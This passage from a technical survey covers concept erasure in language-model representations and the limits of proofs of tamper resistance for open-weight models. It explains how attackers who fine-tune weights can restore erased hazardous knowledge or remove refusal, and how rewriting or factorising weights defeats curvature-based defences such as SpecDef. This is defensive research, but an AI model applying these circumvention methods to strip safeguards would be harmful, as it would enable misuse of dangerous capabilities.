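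$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z)=2p^2(1-p)^2\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[\phi(R)\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[\phi(R)\mid Z=0]\big\|^2.$$

This is again the difference in means, but computed on features. With Gaussian features, two distributions that have the same average features must be the same distribution. A kernel with this property is called characteristic, and with characteristic kernels HSIC is zero only when $R$ and $Z$ are independent.

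In the example with two spreads and $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.577 for two random points from the narrow class, 0.333 for two from the wide class, and 0.408 for one from each. The squared distance between the average features is 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.408, or about 0.094, and HSIC is an eighth of that, 0.012. With a linear kernel, HSIC would be exactly 0.

### Why linear erasure in a feature space falls short

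One approach is to map representations into a kernel's feature space and run a linear erasure method there. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) does this with the game behind RLACE. A nonlinear probe can still recover the concept from the erased features, as the product example shows. The kernel $(x^\top x'+1)^2$ has six features, which are, up to scaling, $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$. Only $x_1x_2$ has different averages in the two classes, so a linear eraser deletes it. No linear probe can then find the concept in the other five features, but they include $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a probe that multiplies these two recovers the concept perfectly.

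Switching to a Gaussian kernel does not solve this by itself. Equal average features imply equal distributions only when the feature lists come from actual points, and the edited lists generally do not. For example, no point has $x_1=1$, $x_2=1$ and $x_1x_2=0$. Recovering a representation that a model can use requires finding a point whose features are close to the edited list. This is called the pre-image problem. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network to find such points, but they found that protection against one kernel did not carry over to other kernels or to a small neural network.

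Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reverse the order of the steps. Their method, Obliviator, first transforms the representation with a trained network $r$ and then computes the features of the result. Those features belong to actual points, so an HSIC of zero does imply independence. The ideal objective is

$$\min_{r}\ \max_{f,g}\ \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(r(X)),\,g(Z)\big),$$

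where $f$ and $g$ range over functions of limited size in the kernels' function spaces. The limit keeps them smooth. Without it, a sufficiently spiky function could correlate with the labels in any finite sample, even if the code and the concept were independent.

A network that sent every input to the same point would satisfy this objective, so Obliviator also rewards dependence on things worth keeping. In each round it minimises

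$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z)-\tau_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,X)-\tau_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,X_{\text{prev}})-\tau_3\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Y),$$

where $X$ is the original representation, $X_{\text{prev}}$ is the input to the current round, and $Y$ is the label of a task to preserve, if there is one. After each round, a second step looks among the features that are uncorrelated with the concept and keeps those that correlate most with $X$, $X_{\text{prev}}$ and $Y$. The next round starts from these. Unlike LEACE, Obliviator has no closed formula, and its training may settle on a poor solution.

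The reward terms are also an unreliable measure of how much information a code keeps. Multiplying every number in a code by 0.001 loses no information, since dividing by 0.001 restores the original, but it reduces a Gaussian HSIC with fixed $\sigma$ almost to zero. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use this scaling argument to prove that no fixed function converts HSIC into the amount of information two variables share. Obliviator normalises its quantities, which helps, but they argue that a high HSIC still isn't generally equivalent to keeping the most information.

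### When erasure loses nothing else

Simai and colleagues replace the reward terms with reconstruction. Their conditional autoencoder has an encoder, which turns $X$ into a code $R=r(X)$, and a decoder $d$, which tries to rebuild $X$ from the code and the concept label. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X-d(R,Z)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z).$$

Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code can omit the concept without making reconstruction worse.

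Their theorem assumes that $X=f(U,Z)$, where $U$ is everything about the input other than the concept. It also assumes that $U$ and $Z$ are independent, that no two combinations of $U$ and $Z$ produce the same representation, and that all the variables are discrete. Suppose the decoder always rebuilds $X$ exactly and $R$ is independent of $Z$. Then

$$I(X;R)=H(X\mid Z)=H(U),$$

and no other deterministic code that is independent of the concept shares more information with $X$. Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

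The proof takes three lines. The encoder computes $R$ from $X$ alone, so adding $Z$ to $X$ changes nothing:

$$
\begin{aligned}
I(X;R)&=I(X,Z;R)\\
&=I(Z;R)+I(X;R\mid Z)\\
&=0+H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid R,Z).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last term is never negative, and perfect reconstruction makes it zero, so no other independent code does better. For a fixed label, each value of $U$ gives exactly one $X$, so $H(X\mid Z) = H(U)$.

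The theorem assumes erasure, since it assumes that the code is independent of the label. It then proves that if reconstruction is perfect, the code has kept as much information as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) had already proved the same upper limit, $H(X\mid Z)$, and that a code reaches it when the code and the label together determine $X$.

The product example has such a code, $(x_1,|x_2|)$. For any values of these two, $x_2$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the code carries no information about the sign of $x_1x_2$. Given the label, a decoder can compute the sign of $x_2$ and recover both numbers. A linear edit loses much more information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection that makes the class distributions match, but here any such projection must delete $x_1$ or $x_2$ entirely.

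"Nothing else lost" holds only for someone who has the label. Suppose half of all requests concern chemistry and half cooking, and half of the requests on each topic are harmful. A code could give 0 to harmful chemistry and harmless cooking, and 1 to harmless chemistry and harmful cooking. This code satisfies the theorem because it is independent of harmfulness and, together with the label, determines the request. Without the label, however, it carries no information about the topic. Simai and colleagues exclude such mix-ups with an extra assumption when they prove that their decoder can change the concept without changing anything else. For discrete $U$, assuming that no two values of $U$ are equally likely is enough.

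### Could the assumptions hold for harmfulness?

The representation has to determine the label. In the example with two spreads it doesn't, because $x=2$ can come from either class. A code that could rebuild every number in both classes would have to distinguish all of them, so it would reveal $x$ and any information $x$ carries about the class. Text often doesn't determine harmfulness either. For example, a question about opening a locked car may come from its owner or a thief, and the text may not show which.

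Independence between the concept and everything worth keeping is a much stronger requirement. Simai and colleagues call it idealised, and it does not hold in their own data on toxic prompts. When they grouped the prompts into 20 topics, topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They treat this as a limit on how far any method can erase toxicity without destroying content. Topic is probably an even better predictor of harmfulness in requests for help with serious harm, since few people ask harmless questions about making nerve agents. A developer could build a dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests on each topic, but independence in that dataset would not carry over to real use.

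To see what happens as the assumption fails, Simai and colleagues built artificial representations from three hidden numbers and made the concept depend on one of them to varying degrees. A nonlinear probe stayed near chance at every degree of dependence. The encoder kept the two unrelated numbers almost perfectly but lost more of the related one as the dependence grew. So dependence need not prevent erasure, but it increases how much other information is lost.

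Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower bound on the error that such erasure causes. Suppose a classifier sees only a code that is independent of harmfulness and must predict whether a request is about chemistry. It will predict chemistry at the same rate, $q$, for harmful and harmless requests. If the true shares of chemistry requests are $p_1$ among harmful requests and $p_0$ among harmless ones, the classifier's error rates in the two groups are at least $|p_1-q|$ and $|p_0-q|$, which add up to at least $|p_1-p_0|$. If 40% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones are about chemistry, the two error rates must sum to at least 35 percentage points.

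The bound is at its worst for refusal. A model whose only input was such a code would refuse harmful and harmless requests at the same rate. If it refused 30% of each, it would wrongly answer 70% of the harmful requests and wrongly decline 30% of the harmless ones. These two error rates sum to 1 whatever the refusal rate, so a developer who wants selective refusal cannot erase harmfulness completely. Erasure makes more sense for a narrower concept, such as a particular body of dangerous knowledge, but the same bound then applies to any legitimate subject that tends to occur with it.

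Erasing the concept within each topic as well as overall is more costly still. As the previous section described, no edit can do both for linear probes and keep a linear signal for the topic when topic and concept are associated. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reports the corresponding result for independence. For a topic $Y$ with two values, the reason fits on one line. If $R$ is independent of $Z$ within each topic, then

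$$P(R\mid Z=1)-P(R\mid Z=0)=(p_1-p_0)\,\big[P(R\mid Y=1)-P(R\mid Y=0)\big].$$

Overall independence makes the left side zero. If $p_1\neq p_0$, the bracket must be zero too, so the code carries no information about the topic.

### What finite training can reach

LEACE satisfies its condition exactly on the data used to fit it, but there is no comparable check for nonlinear erasure. If every input in a sample has its own code, a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise the class of each code. Independence therefore has to be a claim about the whole population of inputs, and training uses only a sample.

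Simai and colleagues say that their theorem describes representations that meet its conditions and does not show that training will find one. They also prove a guarantee for imperfect reconstruction. If the average squared error is $\varepsilon$, and a change in $X$ never changes the recovered $U$ by more than $L$ times as much, then $U$ is recoverable with average squared error at most $L^2\varepsilon$. This result applies to continuous representations, but nobody knows $L$ for a real language model. More importantly, it covers only what the code keeps. They prove no matching limit on what a probe can recover when independence is only approximate.

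A low HSIC does not rule out an accurate nonlinear probe. Someone could take a code that is independent of the label, round every number to three decimal places, and write the label in the fourth. The similarities between points would hardly change, so HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of ordinary width would stay close to zero, but a probe that read the fourth decimal would be right every time. There is no obvious reason why training would produce such a code. Still, HSIC is most sensitive to smooth patterns, so a low value is only weak evidence that a probe using other kinds of pattern would fail.

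Estimation adds further error. According to *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019), the sample estimate of HSIC approaches the true value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Optimisation can also fail to match the class distributions perfectly. A perfect match would make their averages equal, but training may leave them unequal, so Saillenfest and Lemberger run LEACE before their own method.

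Simai and colleagues tested for leftover dependence by comparing the HSIC of held-out codes with its value after shuffling the labels. On two tweet datasets, they never detected dependence in samples of 1,000, but with samples of 5,000 they detected it in 13 of 20 from one dataset and 10 of 20 from the other. An attacker who can run the model at will can collect far more than 5,000 examples.

An attacker who holds the weights may not need to study the code, because the model computes $X$ before the encoder transforms it and the theorem's guarantee covers only $R$. Anyone running an open-weight model with such an encoder attached can read $X$ directly or remove the encoder. To prevent this, a developer would have to change the weights so that the model never computes the concept, and an attacker could then try to train the concept back in.

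## Proofs about attackers who can retrain the model

The theorems about probes apply to a model with fixed weights, so they don't cover an attacker who trains the model on examples until it relearns an erased concept.

### What a certificate would have to bound

In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues consider attackers who fine-tune the released weights $\theta_0$ on a dataset of their choice. To restore dangerous knowledge, the dataset might hold questions and answers about pathogens. To remove refusal, it might hold harmful requests with compliant answers. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on this dataset. An attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$ specifies the rest of the training, such as which weights may change, the rule that turns gradients into updates, and the step size. For a loss threshold $\epsilon$, recovery time is then

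$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta_0;\mathcal{A})=\min\{t:\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\}.$$

If the loss never gets there, the recovery time is infinite.

A certificate of tamper resistance is a number of updates that a developer can compute from the released model and that no attack in a stated family can beat. Write $\gamma(\theta)$ for the property the developer measures and $\mathfrak{A}$ for the family of attacks. A certificate is then a function $B$ with

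$$B(\gamma(\theta))\ \le\ \inf_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

for every model that the certificate covers.

A certificate is much harder to get than a good test result because it has to cover every attack, including those the developer hasn't tried. If a developer tries twenty attacks and each takes at least 1,000 updates, a twenty-first might still take only ten. A certificate of one update is worthless, because any attack needs at least one update if the model's loss starts above the threshold.

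### Recovery in one step from zero information

The natural candidate for $\gamma$ is the mutual information between the representation and the label. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, which is the best result any erasure method can achieve. If zero mutual information guaranteed slow recovery, nonlinear erasure would also give tamper resistance.

A model with one parameter is a counterexample. The input $X$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label $Y$ equals $X$. The representation, which also serves as the prediction, is $aX$. The developer releases the model with $a=0$, so the representation is 0 for every input and has zero mutual information with the label.

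The attacker trains $a$ with squared error. For any example,

$$\tfrac12(aX-Y)^2=\tfrac12(aX-X)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2X^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2,$$

where the last step uses $X^2=1$. Every example gives the same loss, so the attacker needs only one. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $a-1$, which is −1 at release. A gradient step of size 1 therefore moves $a$ from 0 to 1. The model now outputs $X$ and its loss is zero.

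So any certificate that uses only mutual information and covers this model and attack must satisfy $B(0)\le1$. The release could also include a second set of parameters for ordinary tasks. The attack would leave these untouched, so the attacker would not have to sacrifice utility.

With a step size of 0.1, the same attack takes 22 updates to bring the loss from 0.5 to below 0.005. Someone who tested only that step size would overestimate the recovery time by a factor of 22.

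Recovery is quick because erasure changed the value of the representation without changing how it responds to training. The derivative of $aX$ with respect to $a$ is $X$, whatever the value of $a$. Rosati and colleagues prove a more general version for representations of the form $W\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of features, perhaps from the lower layers of a pretrained model. Setting $W=0$ and $b$ to a constant removes all information about the label. The representation's derivatives with respect to $W$ and $b$ are the same as before the erasure, so the first update can change the representation just as much as it could have before.

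The example does not show that every real erasure will fail quickly. A developer could fairly object that a thorough eraser would have cleaned the features too, and that the example leaves $X$ directly available to the one parameter that has to change. But a developer who relies on the features being clean needs a certificate that measures the features, and the mutual information between one representation and a label does not measure them.

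Even within a single small model, zero information can go with very different recovery times. Let the representation be $abX$, with two trainable parameters. The loss is now $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, and its gradient is

$$\big(b(ab-1),\ a(ab-1)\big).$$

Releasing the model at $(a,b)=(0,1)$ or at $(0,0)$ makes the representation 0 for every input, so it carries no information about the label in either case. At $(0,1)$ the gradient is $(-1,0)$, and one gradient descent step of size 1 moves the parameters to $(1,1)$, where the loss is zero. At $(0,0)$ the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves the parameters and the recovery time for that attack is infinite.

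The infinite recovery time at (0, 0) holds for one attack protocol, in which the attacker trains directly from the released parameters. An attacker who first shifts both parameters slightly, to (0.01, 0.01), can bring the loss below 0.005 in 13 updates of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5. A certificate that also covered attacks with this initial shift could therefore guarantee at most 13 updates.

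Conversely, a model's weights can keep all the information about a harmful example while barely shortening recovery time. Rosati and colleagues describe a one-parameter model that starts at 0 and trains on a single harmful example, whose label is +1 or −1 at random, among many safe examples labelled 0. With a step size of 0.1, the harmful example moves the parameter to a tenth of its label, and each later safe example shrinks the parameter by 10%. The parameter never returns to zero, so its sign always matches the label, and no information about the harmful example is lost. An attacker who fine-tunes on that example with the same step size needs 21 updates to get the loss below 0.005 if the example came last in training, and 22 if twenty safe examples followed it, which is as many as a model that had never seen the example would need.

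### The same function written in different weights

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. In the product model, multiplying $b$ by 10 and dividing $a$ by 10 leaves $ab$ unchanged, so the model gives the same output for every input. This rescaling moves the release from (0, 1) to (0, 10).

Training is much faster from (0, 10) than from (0, 1). Suppose the attacker uses a step size of 0.01. From (0, 1), the first update moves $a$ to 0.01, so the product is 0.01, and the loss takes about 150 updates to fall below 0.005. From (0, 10), the derivative with respect to $a$ is −10, so the first update moves $a$ to 0.1 and completes the attack by bringing the product to $0.1\times10=1$.

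The general rule follows from the chain rule. Let $A$ be an invertible matrix that rewrites the weights without changing the loss, so $\mathcal{L}(A\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for all $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives $\nabla\mathcal{L}(A\theta)=A^{-\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. An attacker who runs gradient descent on the rewritten weights $\theta'=A\theta$ makes the update

$$A\theta_{t+1}=A\theta_t-\eta A^{-\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t),$$

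and multiplying through by $A^{-1}$ shows what this does in the original coordinates:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

The extra matrix $A^{-1}A^{-\top}$ gives each direction its own step size. In the example, $A$ divides $a$ by 10 and multiplies $b$ by 10, so the step for $a$ becomes 100 times larger (a step size of 0.01 acts like 1) and the step for $b$ becomes 100 times smaller.

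Transformers allow rewritings of this kind too, because attention compares tokens using a product of two weight matrices, and scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the product unchanged. This doesn't change the model's outputs, its representations between layers, or any of the quantities that the previous two sections used to judge erasure, including linear guardedness, HSIC and mutual information.

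A certificate based on such a quantity must give the same number to every rewriting of a model. Since it has to be correct for all of them, it cannot exceed the recovery time of the fastest:

$$B(\gamma(\theta))\ \le\ \inf_{g}\ \tau^{\epsilon}(T_g(\theta);\mathcal{A}),$$

where $T_g(\theta)$ runs over the rewritings. This ceiling could still be high if every version of the model learned slowly. The one-step example is what rules out a useful bound at zero information, and the ceiling explains why a slow result for the published weights proves so little.

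Rosati and colleagues tested the effect on a very small version of BERT that they had trained to forget two of four news categories. The released model relearned them in 280 updates. When the model was rewritten without changing its outputs or representations, it relearned them in 25, using the same training examples in the same order. This was a single paired run, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. In larger models with filtered training data, they also found that rewriting could change which model recovered faster.

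Measures of curvature have a related problem, since they can change when the function does not. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives an example from work on certifying that a classifier's loss will stay low under small disturbances. One such certificate uses a measure of flatness computed from the last layer. Adding the same vector to every row of that layer shifts all the class scores equally and leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can make the measure arbitrarily large. Opazo fixes this by centring the rows, which picks the version of the weights with the smallest bound. A certificate of tamper resistance would need something similar for the fastest rewriting of the weights, and a language model has far more rewritings to consider.

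### Slowing an attacker's training

If rewriting can speed up training, a developer can also use it before release to slow down later training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) works out how much training can be slowed this way.

The proofs start from standard results on how many updates gradient descent needs, which leave a developer three ways to hinder retraining. One is to leave the model stuck where no small change lowers the harmful loss. Such places are rare in large networks and hard to find, and random noise in training can move the model out of them. Another is to put the released weights far from any that perform the harmful task. But pretrained weights tend to start close to good weights for many tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have not worked. *Safety Anchor* (2026) gives another reason to doubt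 that distance protects a model. Its experiments restored harmful behaviour while keeping the weights within a distance of 1 from where they started, whereas ordinary training on a benign task moved them by more than 2.

The remaining factor is curvature. For a loss of $\tfrac12Mu^2$, where $M$ is the curvature, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $u$ by $1-\eta M$. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/M$, each step moves $u$ further from the minimum, and training diverges. A developer who raises the curvature to a million therefore forces the attacker to use steps below two millionths, at least along that direction. Computers store weights with limited precision, so updates that small may have no effect.

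SpecDef, the method in the February paper, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large number and adds layers that cancel the change, so the model still computes the same function. (A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) The paper proves that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the enlarged singular value times a factor that depends on how the neighbouring layers align.

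In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the method did stop ordinary fine-tuning. Without it, a version that had unlearned hazardous biology relearned it in 26 to 120 updates, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged at all five learning rates. Even a multiplier of a billion changed the scores on four general benchmarks by no more than one point. Optimisers that adapt to estimated curvature did not get around the method either.

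The standard results give a number of updates that is enough in the worst case, but a particular harmful task may need far fewer. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* to earlier work that measured resistance by the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A high condition number makes the usual upper bound on the remaining loss fall slowly, but the loss itself may fall much faster.

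Two harmful tasks with the same condition number $\kappa$ can require very different numbers of updates, as an example with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, shows. Let the curvature be a million along $u$ and 1 along $v$, so $\kappa$ is a million, and let the step size be one millionth. If the task requires changing $v$ from 0 to 1, the loss starts at 0.5 and takes about 2.3 million updates to fall below 0.005. If the task instead requires changing $u$ from 0 to 0.001, the loss again starts at 0.5, but the gradient is 1,000 instead of 1, and a single update reaches the minimum.

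Nguyen and colleagues prove lower bounds on the loss that remains after a given number of updates, as a certificate requires. Each bound is a share of the initial loss minus a weighted sum of the squared gradients along the attacker's path. The share shrinks slowly when $\kappa$ is large. If the gradients are large, as in the second case, the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a developer should aim for both a high condition number and a "plateau", a region where the harmful loss has small gradients.

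The bound improves on the condition number alone, but it isn't yet a certificate for a language model. The proof assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction at every point, which is not true of deep networks. The bound also depends on gradients at points the attacker has not yet reached, and a developer can measure gradients only near the released weights.

Small gradients alone don't protect a model, because an attacker can take larger steps. Rosati and colleagues showed this in October with a classifier attached to Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They released it with an output of zero for every input, then trained one matrix on four news categories. It reached 70% accuracy after a median of one update. When they shrank the features feeding that matrix to a thousandth of their size, the classifier did not recover in 500 updates. The gradients also shrank by a factor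 of a thousand, but multiplying the learning rate by a million would reproduce the fast run exactly. Protection also requires high curvature, which prevents the larger steps.

The February paper proves that an informed attacker can remove that obstacle. Its first theorem assumes that inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between weight matrices cannot amplify signals much. Under those assumptions, the weight matrices are the only means by which a rewriting can raise curvature without limit. The second theorem gives the price of undoing it. If $M$ is the largest singular value in any of the $n$ layers, the attacker can reduce it to

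$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. A multiplier of a million, for example, is the product of three multipliers of 100, none of which is steep enough to stop training.

The resources the attacker needs therefore grow in proportion to the number of added layers, but only with the logarithm of the developer's multiplier. Squaring the multiplier, from a million to a trillion, only doubles the $k$ needed to get down to the same value. Rosati and colleagues tested the theorem on a language model with 360 million parameters after treating all its layers, which more than doubled its size. Restoring normal fine-tuning took about four times as many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000 and about ten times as many for 10 million. At the upper end, each training update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

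A tenfold increase would be a serious expense for someone fine-tuning a very large model on rented hardware, and many casual users would not know how to do it. The increase would not stop a state, however. The February paper distinguishes a "safety regime", in which nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a "security regime", in which someone is. Slowing convergence can prevent a user from removing safeguards by accident, but it cannot guarantee security. Nguyen and colleagues regard this limit as consistent with their analysis.

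SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people download open weights. The February paper suggested that later work might slow training only on chosen kinds of data. Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues took up that idea in July 2026 in *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. The October paper describes this line of work as giving convergence guarantees under specified assumptions about the attack. These guarantees can help against careless users, but they do not cover an attacker who violates the assumptions, for instance by rewriting the weights first.

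### What the proofs leave standing

None of this weakens the guarantees about probes. A company that keeps its weights private and does not offer fine-tuning can rely on LEACE's guarantee as long as its inputs resemble the fitting data. For an open-weight model, the guarantee applies to the published weights and may fail after the attacker's first update.

The proofs also don't show that erasure is useless against retraining. It may raise the attacker's starting loss or make the remaining gradients less helpful. In the BERT experiment, the model that had forgotten two news categories took an average of 252 updates to relearn them, while a pretrained model that had never trained on the news data took 75. The comparison is imperfect, because the pretrained model was also much less accurate on the other two categories (34% against 96%). Still, a randomly initialised model did not learn the task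 in 1,000 updates, so general pretraining probably accounts for much of the speed in both cases. Erasing one concept would leave most of that pretraining in place.

A certificate would have to include some measure of how training can change the model. Rosati and colleagues derive one relevant result, for attackers who use gradient descent. Suppose that throughout the attack, the model's outputs respond to weight changes at least strongly enough, in the directions that reduce the harmful loss. Then, for small enough step sizes, the excess loss falls geometrically:

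$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}^*\ \le\ (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $\mu$ measures the strength of the response. With $\eta\mu=0.01$, for example, 459 updates are enough to cut the excess loss by 99%.

That is a guarantee for the attacker, but a developer needs a limit on how much progress any allowed attack can make at each update, and that limit must hold as training changes the features. Measuring the response at release is not enough. In the product model, for example, there is no response at (0, 0), but shifting each parameter by 0.01 is enough to start one.

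## Experiments on stored representations: what probes recover after erasure

Most experiments on concept erasure use stored vectors and leave the language model unchanged. Researchers run a frozen model once over a set of labelled texts and store one vector per text. They fit an eraser on part of the data, apply it to all of it, and train new probes on the erased vectors. One probe predicts the erased attribute, and researchers measure leakage by comparing its accuracy on held-out texts with that of always guessing the most common class. Another probe predicts something worth keeping, which measures utility. The probes have to be new because rotating the vectors would make an old probe fail without removing any information.

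The usual test data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies scraped from the web. Each is labeled with a binary gender and one of 28 professions. The task is to erase gender and keep profession, usually from the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer. Always guessing "male" is right about 53.5% of the time. Some professions have far more women than others, so erasing gender and keeping profession are not independent tasks.

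### Gender bias after linear erasure

*LEACE* tests whether erasing gender makes a profession classifier fairer. For each profession, it measures the gap between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier labels correctly, then combines these gaps as a root mean square. Erasure cut the combined gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between each profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

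Refitting the profession classifier to the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. *LEACE* reports that retraining this one linear layer undid about two-thirds of the improvement in fairness. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because linear guardedness equalises averages over all biographies, whereas the gap compares women and men within a profession.

### What a neural network still finds

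The theorem also does not prevent nonlinear probes from recovering gender, and on Bias in Bios they recover nearly all of it. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained small neural networks on BERT's vectors before and after LEACE. Accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 98.6%, so LEACE removed less than 2% of the network's advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3% on word vectors, and from 88.0% to 84.5% on tweets labelled by dialect, the dataset's proxy for race. Chance is 50% in both cases.

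Image models give a similar result. In the face experiments by He and colleagues, linear attackers were close to chance on new faces, but neural network attackers reached average AUROCs between 0.863 and 0.903, depending on the model.

These numbers matter for a language model because its later layers are nonlinear. In the earlier example, a single number averages 0 in both classes but has a standard deviation of 1 in the first class and 2 in the second. A feed-forward layer can compute the number's absolute value with only two units, one that passes on positive values and one that passes on negative values with the sign flipped. The absolute value averages 0.80 in the first class and 1.60 in the second, so a linear probe at the next layer can recover the concept again.

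A given model may not contain those two units. Its weights are fixed, while a probe is trained to find the concept and can use patterns that the model ignores. So linearly erasing a concept at one layer is weak evidence that the model has stopped using it, and recovering the concept with a nonlinear probe is weak evidence that the model still uses it.

The choice of eraser can also change an experiment's conclusion. Erasing part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT with LEACE suggested that layer 11 matters most, but the same test with INLP suggested layer 6. INLP deletes so many more dimensions that much of its effect may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

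### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer to try to stop the concept from reappearing. The erasers have to be fitted in order because editing the first layer changes the second layer's input, so an eraser fitted to the second layer of the unedited model might not remove the concept. The procedure fits an eraser at one layer, applies it, runs the edited vectors through the next layer, and repeats.

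*LEACE* reports scrubbing part-of-speech information from seven language models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test the result. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. The test measured how many bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. As a control, the researchers deleted as many random directions as erasing the part-of-speech labels required.

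| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL is an older linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between features. The last column gives the score of a baseline that predicts each token only from its overall frequency.

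The researchers concluded that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. That is probably right, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. SAL and LEACE both prevent linear classifiers from recovering the same concept, yet SAL does much more damage, so some of the damage must come from the edit itself. LEACE has this problem too, though to a lesser degree. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the baseline that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information can't by itself explain that, because the baseline doesn't use that information either. The edits must have put the networks into states they handle badly. The random control doesn't rule this out, since random directions probably carry much less variation than the ones that encode parts of speech.

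Scrubbing also solves the nonlinearity problem only partly. It prevents linear probes from recovering the concept from each layer's input, but the layer's nonlinear units can still extract and use the concept before the next eraser runs. Storing the intermediate vectors needed to fit the erasers took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them avoids the storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

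Part of speech is among the broadest concepts in language. A developer would want to erase a much narrower concept, such as one area of virology, and the researchers called for tests that use narrower concepts and measure behaviour.

### What stronger erasure costs

The same researchers conjectured that editing representations to stop every nonlinear probe will also destroy other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated. Later methods have brought nonlinear probes close to chance on Bias in Bios, but all of them have lost some profession accuracy.

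The table compares the methods on BERT's vectors. FaRM and KRaM are older nonlinear methods that spread out the representations within each gender. Density matching is Saillenfest and Lemberger's projection, applied here after LEACE. Its rank is how many of the 768 dimensions it keeps.

| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | 98.6 | 79.8 |
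| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Density matching, rank 500 | 79.7 | 75.5 |
| Density matching, rank 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| Density matching, rank 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Density matching, rank 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |

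The last three rows come from Simai and colleagues, who tested with a larger probe than the one used for the other rows, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The autoencoder's lead over Obliviator is not small, though, and the autoencoder used no profession labels.

With density matching, going from rank 500 to rank 250 lowers gender accuracy by 20 points and profession accuracy by about 5. Going from rank 150 to rank 50 lowers gender accuracy by less than 2 more points and profession accuracy by 11. Removing the last traces of gender therefore loses by far the most profession accuracy per point of gender accuracy removed, and a defence against a determined attacker would have to remove those traces too.

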